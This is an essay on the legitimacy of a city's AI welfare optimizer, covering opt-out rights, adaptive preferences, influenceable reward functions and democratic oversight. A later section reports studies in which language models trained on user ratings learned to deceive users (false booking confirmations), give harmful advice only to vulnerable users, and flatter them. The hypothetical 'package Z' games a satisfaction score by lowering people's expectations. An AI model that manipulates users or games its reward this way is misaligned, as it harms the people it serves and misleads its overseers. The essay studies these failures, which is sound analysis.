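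Exit can strengthen voice too. Hirschman thought that a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave. In a 1993 essay on East Germany, he argued that departures to the West had removed the government's critics for decades, but that the mass departures of 1989 set off protests among those who stayed.

### What a resident might leave

"Opting out" of the city's system could mean refusing to be measured, refusing to be steered, or giving up a service altogether.

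| What she leaves | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The city no longer collects her survey answers and service records for the optimizer | The optimizer still chooses the services she uses |
| Steering | The city no longer sends her messages or ranks her options using predictions about her | The city still measures her and provides the service |
| The service | She no longer uses the clinic or community centre | Her taxes still pay for it, and the city may keep her old records |

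When an operator bundles surveys, messages and services together, it is hard to tell which of them people accept. If a lonely widower can stop the operator's Sunday texts only by giving up the community centre, his continued visits don't show that he accepts the texts. If the choices were separate, he could answer the annual survey and keep going to lunch at the centre without getting any more messages.

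### Does the freedom to leave make the system legitimate?

Staying under the optimizer counts as accepting it only if people have a reasonable alternative, and the argument from consent has the same limit. The city is the only provider of guaranteed home care, so the 500 people who depend on it could escape the council's decisions only by moving.

Leaving can also be too difficult for staying to count as agreement. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume mocked the idea that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language freely consents to his government by staying in the country. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Leaving a social media platform is easier, but still hard when a user's friends and local groups are all there.

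The city may not recognize group B's departure as a complaint. Average satisfaction rises when dissatisfied residents leave, so a system that maximized that average would count the departure as a success.

Even when leaving is easy, people can be affected by data collected from others. *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), by the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, distinguishes a person's vertical relation with the organisation that collects her data from her horizontal relations with other people who share relevant features with her. In one example, photographs of one man's tattoo help to train software that leads the authorities to another man with the same tattoo. The second man never gave the company any data, so he has none to withdraw.

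The widower is in a similar position. The city's model predicted his loneliness from data on residents with similar records. If he withdrew his bus and survey data but the city still knew his age and address, it could make a cruder prediction from his neighbours' answers. His own data may also affect how the city treats them. Viljoen concludes that individual control over data can't settle what people owe each other when one person's data affects another, and she favours democratic institutions that govern data collectively. Individual refusal still has some value because it prevents the city from keeping a detailed file on him, but it can't take him outside the system.

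### Partial exit as a discipline

One reply is that exit can be useful even if it isn't open to everyone. Hirschman thought the best mix was some alert customers, whose departure warns the provider, and some slower ones, whose loyalty gives it time to improve. A provider that fears losing 5% of its users may treat the other 95% better.

People do use partial exit this way. Twelve participants interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) had stopped using a platform or switched to another when its recommendations became repetitive or no longer matched their interests. One man's feed filled with content about AI after he watched a couple of videos about OpenAI. He stayed away for a while and saw less of it when he came back.

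Companies care about this kind of loss. *Measuring Risk* (2026), a study of platforms by KGI, a Georgetown University institute, reports that TikTok's leadership initially required that new screen-time tools reduce usage by no more than 5 per cent. The limit supports the reply, because it shows that the company closely watched small changes in use. But it also gave designers a reason to keep the tools weak.

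A council has less to lose when residents refuse the texts, because it still collects their taxes and may even save money when somebody stops using a clinic. Publishing each district's refusal rate every three months would make exit more embarrassing, and the council could also tie part of the contractor's fee to that rate. These measures might improve the contractor's behavior, but fear of losing users wouldn't give the contractor the right to choose the city's target or weights.

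### When refusing changes the result

Suppose the council has authorized a weight of 1.5 for group B, so package Y beats package X by 9,000 to 8,000. Then 5,000 of group B's 20,000 residents refuse measurement. They would still benefit from Y's counselling, but the choice of package now depends on how the software counts people it can't measure.

| Situation | Score of X | Score of Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
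| Nobody refuses | 8,000 | 20,000 × 0.30 × 1.5 = 9,000 | Y |
| 5,000 refuse, and the system counts only measured residents | 8,000 | 15,000 × 0.30 × 1.5 = 6,750 | X |
| 5,000 refuse, and the city reweights | 8,000 | 15,000 × 4/3 × 0.30 × 1.5 = 9,000 | Y |
| The city reweights, but those who stay gain only 0.20 | 8,000 | 15,000 × 4/3 × 0.20 × 1.5 = 6,000 | X |

Without reweighting, 2,223 refusals in group B, about 11 per cent of the group, would reverse the choice. If both groups refused at the same rate, the choice would stay the same, because both scores would fall in proportion. A system that counts only measured residents therefore penalizes a group that values its privacy more than others do. A woman in group B could not keep her records private without making counselling less likely for her neighbours.

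*Population reweighting* corrects this by counting each measured resident as more than one person. If 15,000 of 20,000 people are still measured, each counts as 20,000 ÷ 15,000 = 4/3 of a person. The city needs to know only the group's total size, which a census could establish without any survey answers. Statisticians routinely make similar corrections when some kinds of people respond to a survey less often.

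Reweighting assumes that the people who refuse would gain about as much as those who stay. The last row of the table shows a case where they wouldn't. The true average gain is still 0.30, but the 5,000 who left would gain 0.60 each and the 15,000 who stayed only 0.20. Package Y is worth 9,000, but the system scores it at 6,000 and picks X. This could happen if residents who have had a breakdown need counselling most and are also the most reluctant to let the city keep a record of it. Reweighting could also score Y too high, if the refusers distrust the city so much that they would never use its counselling.

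Reweighting separately by age and district helps if those features explain how people who opt out differ from those who stay. It doesn't help if, within one district and age group, the people who opt out are the ones in distress. The city can't check for this, because it has no data on them.

The city can calculate how much the missing residents would have to gain for Y to match X. In the last row, the measured residents contribute 15,000 × 0.20 × 1.5 = 4,500 to Y's score. Y needs another 3,500, so the missing residents would have to gain about 0.47 points each. The city could publish that number and let councillors judge whether it is plausible, instead of having the software treat everyone who left as average.

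### England's GP-data scheme

In May 2021, the British government announced a plan to collect coded medical records from GP surgeries across England in one database. Details that directly identified patients would be replaced before the records left the surgery. *Collecting GP data* (2021), an advice sheet from the campaign group medConfidential, explained two ways patients could refuse. A Type 1 opt-out kept identifiable records at the surgery, except for uses in the patient's own care. A National Data Opt-out let the central body, NHS Digital, collect the records but restricted who could have them for planning and research. Opting out did not affect a patient's care.

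Patients who used the national opt-out could believe that they had refused to be measured when they had refused only some later uses of their data. A surgery's notice, Practice365's *General Practice Data for Planning & Research*, told patients that the opt-out would not apply to the collection itself, which the law required. According to Understanding Patient Data, it also doesn't apply to anonymised data or high-level statistics. medConfidential warned that a Type 1 opt-out registered after the uploads began would not remove the history already taken.

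Computer Weekly's *Over a million opt out of NHS data-sharing* reported 107,249 national opt-outs in May and 1,275,153 in June, after the press took up the story. In *NHS national data opt-outs*, Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024) found that the share of registered patients who had opted out rose from 2.77 to 4.97 per cent in June and reached 5.40 per cent by January 2024.

The government retreated even though about 95 per cent of patients had not opted out. It first postponed the start from July to September to give people more time to decide, according to WiredGov's *Collection of GP Data for Planning and Research to go ahead*. Ministers then dropped the September date and promised that patients who opted out after their records were uploaded could have them deleted. Exit and voice worked together here, as they had in East Germany. The opt-outs were probably not the only cause of the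 retreat, since doctors' organisations were also demanding better communication with patients.

Tazare and colleagues found that 5.53 per cent of women and 4.41 per cent of men had opted out. Rates by area ranged from 2.31 per cent in Doncaster to 11.35 per cent in Oldham, with no clear relation to deprivation. If group A refused at Doncaster's rate, group B refused at Oldham's, and the city counted only measured residents, X would score about 7,815 and Y about 7,979. Y would still win, but by 164 instead of 1,000. Refusal at English rates would therefore matter mainly in close decisions.

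Opt-outs can bias research as well as shrink its samples. Tazare and colleagues imagine a study of whether anxiety is linked to a rare cancer when there is no link. If people with either condition are more or less likely than others to opt out, the remaining records can show a false link. The researchers conclude that nobody can measure or fully correct this bias using the remaining data, although earlier studies suggested that a major research database was still broadly representative in May 2021, before the surge in opt-outs.

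### The non-profiled feed

European law also lets people refuse steering based on profiling while keeping the service. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that this covers recommended advertisements as well as posts. Under Article 27, a platform that offers several versions must make the choice between them directly and easily accessible.

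Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people use the option. Fabbri (2026) reports in *Ineffective by design* that in August 2025 the European Commission was still seeking outside experts to find out how often users switch.

Surveys give only a rough idea of demand for opting out. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) describes a 2022 survey of 6,217 people in six countries, in which 19.4 per cent said they would choose a non-personalized feed and a quarter didn't know. These answers are intentions, and the alternative offered was a feed in random order, which is probably less appealing than a newest-first feed. *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender*, from the campaign group People v. Big Tech, reports much wider support for turning profiling off. The questions and countries differed, but people could also consistently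 want a platform to change its default and never get round to changing their own settings.

Optional tools can have very few users. KGI reports that Meta correctly predicted that 99 per cent of teenagers would not use an optional break reminder. In a related press release, KGI cites litigation documents showing that only 0.33 per cent of Snap's teenage users were enrolled in its main family safety tool. These tools do different jobs from a feed setting, so the figures don't measure how many people use the Article 38 option.

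Some people don't opt out because the settings put them off, so low take-up doesn't prove that a platform's users are content, though many of them may be. WIK's *Consumer experiences with DSA-related settings and handling problematic content*, based on 3,252 respondents in Germany, found that some people did not know about certain options and that many gave up partway when they expected far-reaching consequences. The alternative users get by opting out may also be poor. Sitra's *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms* judged that Snapchat's alternative probably complied with the law but gave users as bad an experience as possible, partly because it mixed friends' posts with unfiltered ones.

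### Bits of Freedom against Meta

A Dutch court has ruled on how easy this kind of exit must be. Facebook and Instagram offered a chronological feed, but according to IRIS Merlin, a European legal newsletter, they did not display it prominently and switched back to the profiled feed after a user closed the app. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta shortly before the Dutch parliamentary elections of October 2025.

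The Amsterdam District Court ruled for the group on 2 October. Fabbri explains that Meta had treated moving between sections of an app as undoing the user's choice. The court rejected this because someone who has actively switched off profiling isn't asking for it back by opening another page. It found that making people choose again each time causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. The court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice and make the option easy to find, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

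Meta argued that the order should apply only until the election and that the changes would take six to twelve months, so accepting both arguments would have meant no change at all. The appeal court suspended the order until 31 December 2025, after the election. Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026 for all but about 4 per cent of users.

On 10 March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which would take 100 days to reach instead of 50. Meta had withdrawn its challenge to the finding that it broke the Digital Services Act, but only for this appeal, and told the court it would still contest the finding in full proceedings. It has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law.

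Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported in August, after months of testing, that Meta now appeared to comply. The group needed help from users and technical experts to check this, partly because Meta showed different people different versions of the same screen. A single user would have found it very hard to tell whether Meta was ignoring her choice or testing a design.

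The ruling left one drawback of opting out in place. Bits of Freedom had complained that people who chose the non-profiled feed lost useful functions, but the appeal court set this aside because the group had not attached a claim to it. Fabbri asks whether people will use the control they now have. Meta could help answer this by comparing how many people choose the non-profiled feed in the Netherlands and in countries that still have the old design. Much higher take-up in the Netherlands would suggest that people had stayed on the profiled feed more because switching was inconvenient than because they were content with it.

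### The right to object and a human alternative

Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a more general way to refuse. A person may object, on grounds relating to her situation, when an organisation processes her data for a public task or for its legitimate interests. The organisation must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override hers, or needs the data for a legal claim. The right to object to direct marketing is absolute. The article also covers profiling, so the widower could object to the city's predictions about him as well as to its use of his bus records.

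The right to object is weaker when data is used for measurement. A public body that processes data for statistics can refuse an objection if it needs the data for a task in the public interest. The city could argue that an accurate average requires everyone's records, and the opt-out calculation would partly support that argument. The argument would be less convincing if reweighting could correct for the missing records. In either case, objecting would not change which package the city runs.

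Some proposals go further and guarantee access to the service without the software. The US *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding document the White House published in 2022, proposed letting people choose a human alternative to an automated system where appropriate. A 2024 Brussels regional law requires public bodies that move services online to keep offline access to them. Offline access also protects people who never made a choice about automation, such as residents without smartphones.

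The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that people would often do better with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision than with a right to a human one, because human officials can also be biased and inconsistent. Amsterdam's own analysis, which found that its caseworkers wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, supports his point. But Huq's argument concerns the quality of decisions, and a resident may want a person for other reasons, such as needing to explain something the forms don't cover.

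A human alternative is a real option only if people who choose it can still get the service. Suppose the software assigns counselling appointments within two weeks, while residents who ask for a caseworker wait three months. Most people in distress would accept the software, whatever they thought of it. The city would have to guarantee the same eligibility rules and maximum wait on both routes, and pay for enough caseworkers to keep within that limit. Even then, a caseworker could arrange an appointment only if the city had funded counselling that week.

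## When the system shapes the preferences it is judged by

A resident may become more satisfied because her life improves or because she comes to expect less from it, and her survey answer doesn't show which happened. If the optimizer could lower residents' expectations, it could raise its score that way. It could also face fewer objections, since people appeal, petition or opt out when they are dissatisfied with a system.

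### Sour grapes and small mercies

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour grapes*, first published in 1983, to explain *adaptive preferences*, which people lower or change to fit limited options. He was criticizing utilitarianism. If policy should satisfy people's wants, the fox loses nothing when he is kept from the grapes, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his preference is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

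Elster's fox adapts its desires without noticing, to escape the frustration of wanting something out of reach. The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with people who have lived with deprivation for so long that they ask for little. He argued that someone who is hungry, ill and homeless can still be happy if she has "learned to have 'realistic' desires and to take pleasure in small mercies" (quoted in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*).

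The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applies the term to people who don't want basic goods, such as health or education, because injustice, ignorance or habit has distorted their preferences. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes malnourished women in a dry region of India who had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to question their situation. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, which draws on a project about young people who rejected higher education, calls the fox's reaction retroactive rationalisation and contrasts it with the self-abnegation that worried Sen and Nussbaum.

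These theories can give officials an excuse to ignore poor people. If they can dismiss a satisfied answer from a woman in a damp flat as adaptation, they can dismiss anything else she tells them. The philosopher Serene Khader therefore uses a stricter definition, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* sets out. The preference must be inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, she must have formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and she might change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions. Khader also warns of three mistakes:

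- Observers may mistake a lack of options for a preference. A woman who takes the only job in town may not like it.
- They may misread a trade-off. In Khader's example, a woman has unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV, because refusing could cost her her income and physical safety. She still cares about her health.
- They may mistake an unfamiliar way of life for deprivation.

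Evidence is mixed on how common adaptation is. LibreTexts cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of a British cohort born in 1970, in which past disadvantage strongly influenced whether 16-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to do so. It also cites David Clark, who found only limited support for the adaptation argument in development studies. Khader recommends discussing a suspected adaptive preference with the people who hold it before trying to change anything. For the city, that would rule out marking down group B's answers on the assumption that its members don't know how badly off they are.

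### Learning, character change and scale shift

Suppose a woman in group B still lives in her damp flat, and her life-satisfaction answer has risen from 5 to 6. She may have adapted to the flat, but the rise could have other explanations.

| What happened | Example | If the city offered her a dry flat |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive preference | She gave up on a dry flat because she thought she would never get one | She would probably want it again |
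| Learning | She stayed in a dry flat across town and found it noisy and far from her friends | She would still turn it down |
| Deliberate character change | She decided to care less about comfort and worked at it | She might accept, but could do without it |
| Scale shift | She feels the same, but after reading about a famine she keeps the lowest scores for people who are starving | She would want it as much as ever |

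The last column is a version of a test Elster proposes. An adaptive preference tends to reverse when the missing option returns, whereas a preference based on experience usually doesn't. Deliberate change differs from both because the person chooses it. *Sour grapes* quotes the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, who thought the fox's conclusion would have been good Buddhism if he had reached it by seeing through his desire instead of deceiving himself about the grapes.

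A *scale shift* is a change in how people use the numbers on a rating scale. Survey researchers can look for one by asking respondents to rate a short description of an imaginary person's life, then to rate the same description a year later. If group B's rating rises from 4 to 4.5, its members have become more generous with the scale or have lowered their standards. The ratings don't show which, but either way a higher score isn't evidence of better lives.

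### Package Z

Reported satisfaction depends on a person's circumstances and on the standards she judges them by. In a deliberately simple model, let c be the quality of her circumstances and a the standard she applies, both in points on the satisfaction scale. Her answer is then:

s = 5 + c − a

An average member of group B has circumstances c = 4 and a standard a = 4, so she answers 5. Package Y improves her circumstances to 4.3, and her answer rises to 5.3. Suppose the optimizer finds a third option, package Z, which sends group B messages such as "Most people wait longer than you do" and "Nobody's home is perfect." The messages lower her standard to 3.5 and leave her circumstances at 4, so her answer rises to 5.5.

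| | Package X | Package Y | Package Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| WELLBYs over a year, equal weights | 8,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| WELLBYs with a weight of 1.5 on group B | 8,000 | 9,000 | 15,000 |
| City average afterwards | 7.08 | 7.06 | 7.10 |
| Gap between the groups afterwards | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Improvement in circumstances | 0.10 for group A | 0.30 for group B | None |

Package Z wins with equal weights, and by even more if the council gives group B priority. It also narrows the gap between the groups the most, so a council that judged fairness by satisfaction scores would consider it the best policy yet. The guarantee of home care wouldn't exclude Z, because Z doesn't take care away from anyone. The software could find such messages by trial and error, without an engineer having to think of them.

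Package Z would also weaken residents' power to object. If the messages persuade enough people that the present service is as good as anyone could expect, a petition for more counselling could fall short of 1,000 signatures, as it could when better-off residents paid for private care.

The same objective discourages policies that raise expectations. Suppose a course on housing rights improves each group B member's circumstances by 0.2 points, because some landlords make repairs, but raises her standard by 0.4 because she learns what landlords owe her. Her answer falls by 0.2. Across the group the system records a loss of 4,000 WELLBYs, so it would not fund the course. It might have rejected the Indian programme for the same reason.

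A defender of Z could say that contentment is a real benefit. Someone with an incurable illness, for example, may be wise to stop measuring her life by what she did before it. La Fontaine ends his version of the fable by asking whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and would distinguish the good ones by the person's own appraisal of them. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* notes that few critics wholly deny that adaptive preferences matter.

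This defence works best when nobody can change the circumstances. Group B goes without counselling because the city chose something else, and the city could still provide it. By sending the messages, the city would encourage people to accept a limit it had set itself. Unlike someone practising detachment, residents also wouldn't have chosen to expect less, so they would have had no chance to make the appraisal Bruckner relies on.

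### Reward functions that a system can influence

Package Z is an example of a general problem in AI design. Designers usually represent a person's preferences as a fixed reward function, which assigns a number to each action the system might take. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets the function change. Each person has a cognitive state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the system's actions can change. The reward function R_θ depends on this state, so the same action can be good according to one θ and bad according to another. Designers then have to choose which θ to judge it by.

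In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one anyway, he gives it −100, but he becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives each later one +100. After three rounds the total is:

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

A system that adds up his reactions as they occur will therefore convert him. Bob's original self would want it never to show him conspiracy theories, while his converted self would want it always to show them, so no policy is best by both standards. The mathematics can't establish which self is right, because the same numbers would fit a man who hates his first piano lesson and later loves playing.

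Package Z is an easier case. In the simple model, a resident would rate a dry flat above a damp one whether her standard was 4 or 3.5, so by either standard Y improves her life and Z doesn't. Z wins only because the system compares answers given under different standards. If messages convinced her that counselling is for weak people, Bob's problem would arise, because she would then judge package Y itself differently.

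Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might use.

| Objective | Who judges each action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at that moment | The system gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person she becomes | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person she was at the start | She can't benefit from changing her mind |
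| Natural shifts reward | The people she would probably have become without the system | The system can't help her improve on that path, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided that she changes just as she would have without the system | Often the system can do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no account taken of later effects | Some harmful influence pays off at once, and the system is less capable |
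| Privileged reward | One version of her that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her, none of which may prefer that the system had done nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option |

The initial-reward objective seems to handle package Z well, because Z achieves nothing by residents' original standards, but the objective would also preserve the standards of people who had adapted to deprivation before the system started. It can also change people against their later wishes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves that original ambition encourages him to become one and keeps encouraging him after he has come to hate the life.

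Shortening the period over which the system counts gains doesn't reliably prevent influence either. Suppose a version of Z annoys people for ten weeks, lowering their satisfaction to 0.2 points below its starting level, after which it rises to 0.5 points above that level. The messages cause a net loss of half a point-week per person over 13 weeks but a net gain of 19 point-weeks over a year, so the system sends them only if it counts the full year. A short horizon would have prevented this campaign but would encourage clickbait, which pleases people immediately and disappoints them later.

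Carroll and colleagues constructed these small examples to prove that each objective can fail, and they don't estimate how often it would. They also assume that designers know everyone's reward functions, which makes the result more worrying because real designers know much less. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help friends whose preferences change, even without a complete theory of how to do it.

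### Training language models on user feedback

Experiments suggest that this kind of influence can emerge without anyone asking for it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model its developer had already trained to be safe. They had it talk to simulated users, with another model supplying the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They then trained Llama on those ratings and repeated the cycle. The conversations covered therapy, bookings, political questions and advice about risky choices, in 28 varieties with 128,000 different starting points.

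Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted approval for it. When a booking tool failed, the model claimed the booking had succeeded. When giving advice, it left out the drawbacks of risky actions that would put users in a better mood for later ratings.

In another version of the therapy experiment, only 2 per cent of users rewarded bad advice. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and gave harmful advice only to them. In the city, 2 per cent would be 2,000 people, and the harm to them might never show up in an average. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed this behavior. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, although this reasoning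 may not reflect how a model reaches its answers.

The attempted remedies worked only partly. Mixing safety data into the training data helped little in the therapy conversations, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the total. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false claims about bookings. But when the trained model couldn't supply a ticket, it then began encouraging users to stop wanting one, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather.

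These experiments have serious limits. No real people took part, and the researchers call the set-up for risky advice unrealistic. The descriptions of vulnerable users included a hint that the users were gullible, although the effect persisted without the hint. Most of the behaviour was flattery or deception within one or two exchanges, so the experiments don't show that a system can lastingly lower what people expect from life.

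Later evidence involves real users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered people too much. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI gave as one cause a new training signal based on users' ratings, which it said had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers higher and were more willing to use the system again.

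This is closer to package Z, because the answers changed how people judged their own conduct while earning higher ratings. Nobody has yet shown the same effect on life satisfaction over several years. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, review research on longer use and argue that ratings of single conversations miss gradual changes in users. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. They also report concerns that companionship from agreeable AI may make human relationships seem less satisfying. A system with that effect would raise people's standards for human relationships while earning high ratings itself.

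### The circularity argument

If the city can produce satisfaction by changing residents' standards, it can't simply cite their satisfaction as a reason to let it continue. Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, states the underlying idea as the *critical theory principle*: people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the coercive power that needs justifying produced their acceptance. Applied to the city, the argument runs:

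1. The city defends its power to run the optimizer by pointing out that residents accept it.
2. Acceptance doesn't justify a power that produced the acceptance.
3. By lowering the standards that residents apply to their lives and services, the optimizer can produce their acceptance.
4. Therefore, where it has done so, their acceptance doesn't justify the city's power.

A city with a mandate can deny the first premise, because its authority comes from the council's vote. But the mandate expires, and by the next vote residents will have received four years of messages. Unless the city can show that these messages didn't change what people expect of it, a vote to renew the system will be weaker evidence of support than the original vote.

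The second premise needs care because, as Williams admits, it is hard to decide what counts as having been "produced by" coercive power. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, quotes an earlier version in which a person loses her reason to accept a claim once she learns that somebody's power is the *sole* reason she accepts it. A resident who supports the system because her clinic improved has another reason, even if she also received the messages.

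Aytac thinks the principle is too broad for judging states. Some people may support a government because its power over others has become part of their identity. Their support is circular, but nobody has coerced them into it, so Aytac would apply the principle only to domination, which he traces to the intentions of those in power. The narrower principle might not rule out package Z if the software found the messages by trial and error and no official meant to lower anyone's expectations. The broader version seems better for an optimizer, because group B's approval is equally poor evidence whether or not somebody planned it.

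### Schools and laws shape preferences too

Children learn at school to value reading, and people who once disliked a smoking ban may come to prefer clean air. If all such influence destroyed legitimacy, no government could be legitimate. Williams himself observes that people's political convictions are largely products of history, but he doesn't think this is a reason to abandon them.

The argument allows for this because it concerns how a power justifies itself. A school doesn't usually defend its reading lessons only by citing former pupils' approval. The ability to read is a benefit apart from that approval, and it helps pupils find arguments against the school. Parents can inspect the curriculum, and pupils also hear from their families, friends and books. Someone who learns that she values reading because of school will probably still have good reasons to value it, but she may well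 want counselling again if she learns that the city selected messages to make her content without it.

Not every school passes this test. Aytac's example of circular justification is a state that indoctrinates children through compulsory schooling. If a school dropped its lessons on workers' rights because pupils who took them later reported lower satisfaction, it would be doing what package Z does. The optimizer is more worrying than ordinary teaching mainly because it can adjust its messages every week based on how they affect the score the city uses to judge it.

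### What the city could do

One remedy is for the city to randomly exclude some residents from its messages. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, explains that Bernard Williams tests acceptance by asking whether people would still accept their rulers if they weren't subject to force. Nobody can observe that situation directly, but the city could compare the excluded residents with those who receive its messages. If scores have a standard deviation of two points, about 250 people in each group would give the city an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point difference in their average scores.

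The comparison would show that Z raised satisfaction, but not that it did so by lowering standards. To test that, the city could ask the unsteered residents to rate factual descriptions of other people's lives before and after each package. Their ratings should rise after Y and stay the same after Z. The method becomes less reliable as messages spread between neighbours, and it can't detect whether both groups had adapted to deprivation before the experiment.

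Objective indicators, such as damp, waiting times and income, would also remain unchanged under Z. The city could require an investigation whenever satisfaction rises but no indicator improves. Counselling would sometimes trigger an investigation too, because a person can become much less miserable while her flat and income stay the same. The indicators are therefore better for identifying which packages to investigate than for replacing residents' answers.

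The city could instead judge packages by residents' earlier preferences, or by those they would hold after reflection. Standards recorded before the system starts are a useful baseline, but using them forever would prevent people from benefiting when they learn. Reflective preferences allow for learning. Officials could tell a sample of residents, "We sent you messages that were likely to make you expect less from our services," and ask whether they approve. This resembles Khader's method of deliberating with the people concerned, and it lets residents make the appraisal that Bruckner thinks is decisive. But it is slow, and years of messages could also have shaped how people reflect.

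A ban on levers that act on standards would exclude package Z before any comparison, and it has the considerable advantage of not requiring the city to measure expectations. But it would go too far, since therapy often helps people by changing how they judge themselves, and telling residents that repairs take six weeks also changes what they expect. A better rule would let the city provide accurate information and any counselling that people request, but forbid the optimizer to choose or revise messages based on how they affect satisfaction scores. Auditors could check compliance by inspecting the software and its logs.

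No rule about messages can stop people from adapting to the services themselves. If the city chose package X every week for years, members of group B who once wanted counselling might stop applying for it. Their satisfaction could gradually rise, and the drop in applications would make it look as though they no longer needed the service. The city could apply Elster's test by opening counselling in one district for six months and telling residents that places were available. If a long queue formed, the earlier lack of applications would have been poor evidence of what residents wanted.

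## Democratic oversight of a system that keeps changing

A six-month test like that one runs into a practical problem because the optimizer changes every week. It takes in new survey answers and service records and revises its estimates of what each package does, so each week produces a new version of the software. A council that reviews the system once a year has 52 versions to examine. If it orders a six-month inquiry into the current version, the findings will concern software that is 26 versions old.

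Debating the findings takes time as well. Suppose the inquiry lasts d weeks, the council needs another v weeks to vote, and the software updates every u weeks. The vote will then concern software that is this many versions out of date:

(d + v) ÷ u

If an inquiry takes 26 weeks and the debate that follows takes eight, a system updated weekly will be updated 34 times before the debate ends. With daily updates the number would be 238, and with quarterly updates it would be two or three.

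Elected governments receive their authority at one election and must renew it at the next. Engin and colleagues call this periodic legitimacy and argue that it can't keep up with systems that change continuously. They write that a parliament that checks only once a session how well the government oversees its algorithms is "reviewing a historical record".

### Who gains from speed

In *What Is Social Acceleration?*, the sociologist Rosa defines acceleration as an increase in quantity per unit of time and distinguishes three forms. Technical acceleration makes transport, communication and production faster. Social change accelerates when people switch jobs, homes or partners more often. The pace of life rises when people fit more activities into a day. Rosa explains that faster machines often don't give people more free time because the amount they have to do can grow by more than the speed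 does. Someone who can write a message in half the time but has three times as many to write ends up busier.

*Desynchronization* occurs when one part of society changes too fast for another to keep up. In *What are the effects of the acceleration of social rhythms?*, Rosa and Lussault (2014) debate how serious this is. Rosa argues that democratic decisions take longer as the world becomes faster and more complex, so politicians end up reacting to events instead of shaping them. Lussault, a geographer, replies that people and institutions live at many different speeds, and that travel, for example, has stopped getting much faster.

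In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed*, the political theorist Scheuerman argues that power will tend to move to the executive if society increasingly needs fast action and the executive is best equipped to take it. Legislatures owe much of their standing to slow debate among people who disagree, while political thinkers since Machiavelli have associated executives with quick action. Scheuerman was writing about how constitutions adapt, but the city has a similar division. Its council might meet once a month, while the director of services and the contractor can change the software any day.

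Scheuerman says that only systematic research can establish whether speed has this effect. He also questions the assumption that executives are fast and deliberation is slow. A modern executive consists of competing departments that can take a long time over simple tasks, and the belief that deliberation must be slow dates partly from a time when representatives spent days travelling to meet each other.

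Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design and ‘Slow Democracy’*, objects that speed alone doesn't determine what governments can control. They may be able to regulate fast-moving investment decisions, yet they struggle with slow processes such as population ageing and global warming. He also treats the tempo of democracy as something people can design. His objection is strong in the city's case because the council can choose how often the software updates, whereas it can't set the pace of financial markets or a platform based abroad.

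### Does every version need authorization?

Rosa's and Scheuerman's concerns suggest an argument against any optimizer that keeps learning:

1. A system has democratic authorization only if the public or its representatives have deliberated on what it does.
2. Deliberation takes months.
3. The software changes every week.
4. Nobody has therefore deliberated on the version now running.
5. That version therefore has no democratic authorization.

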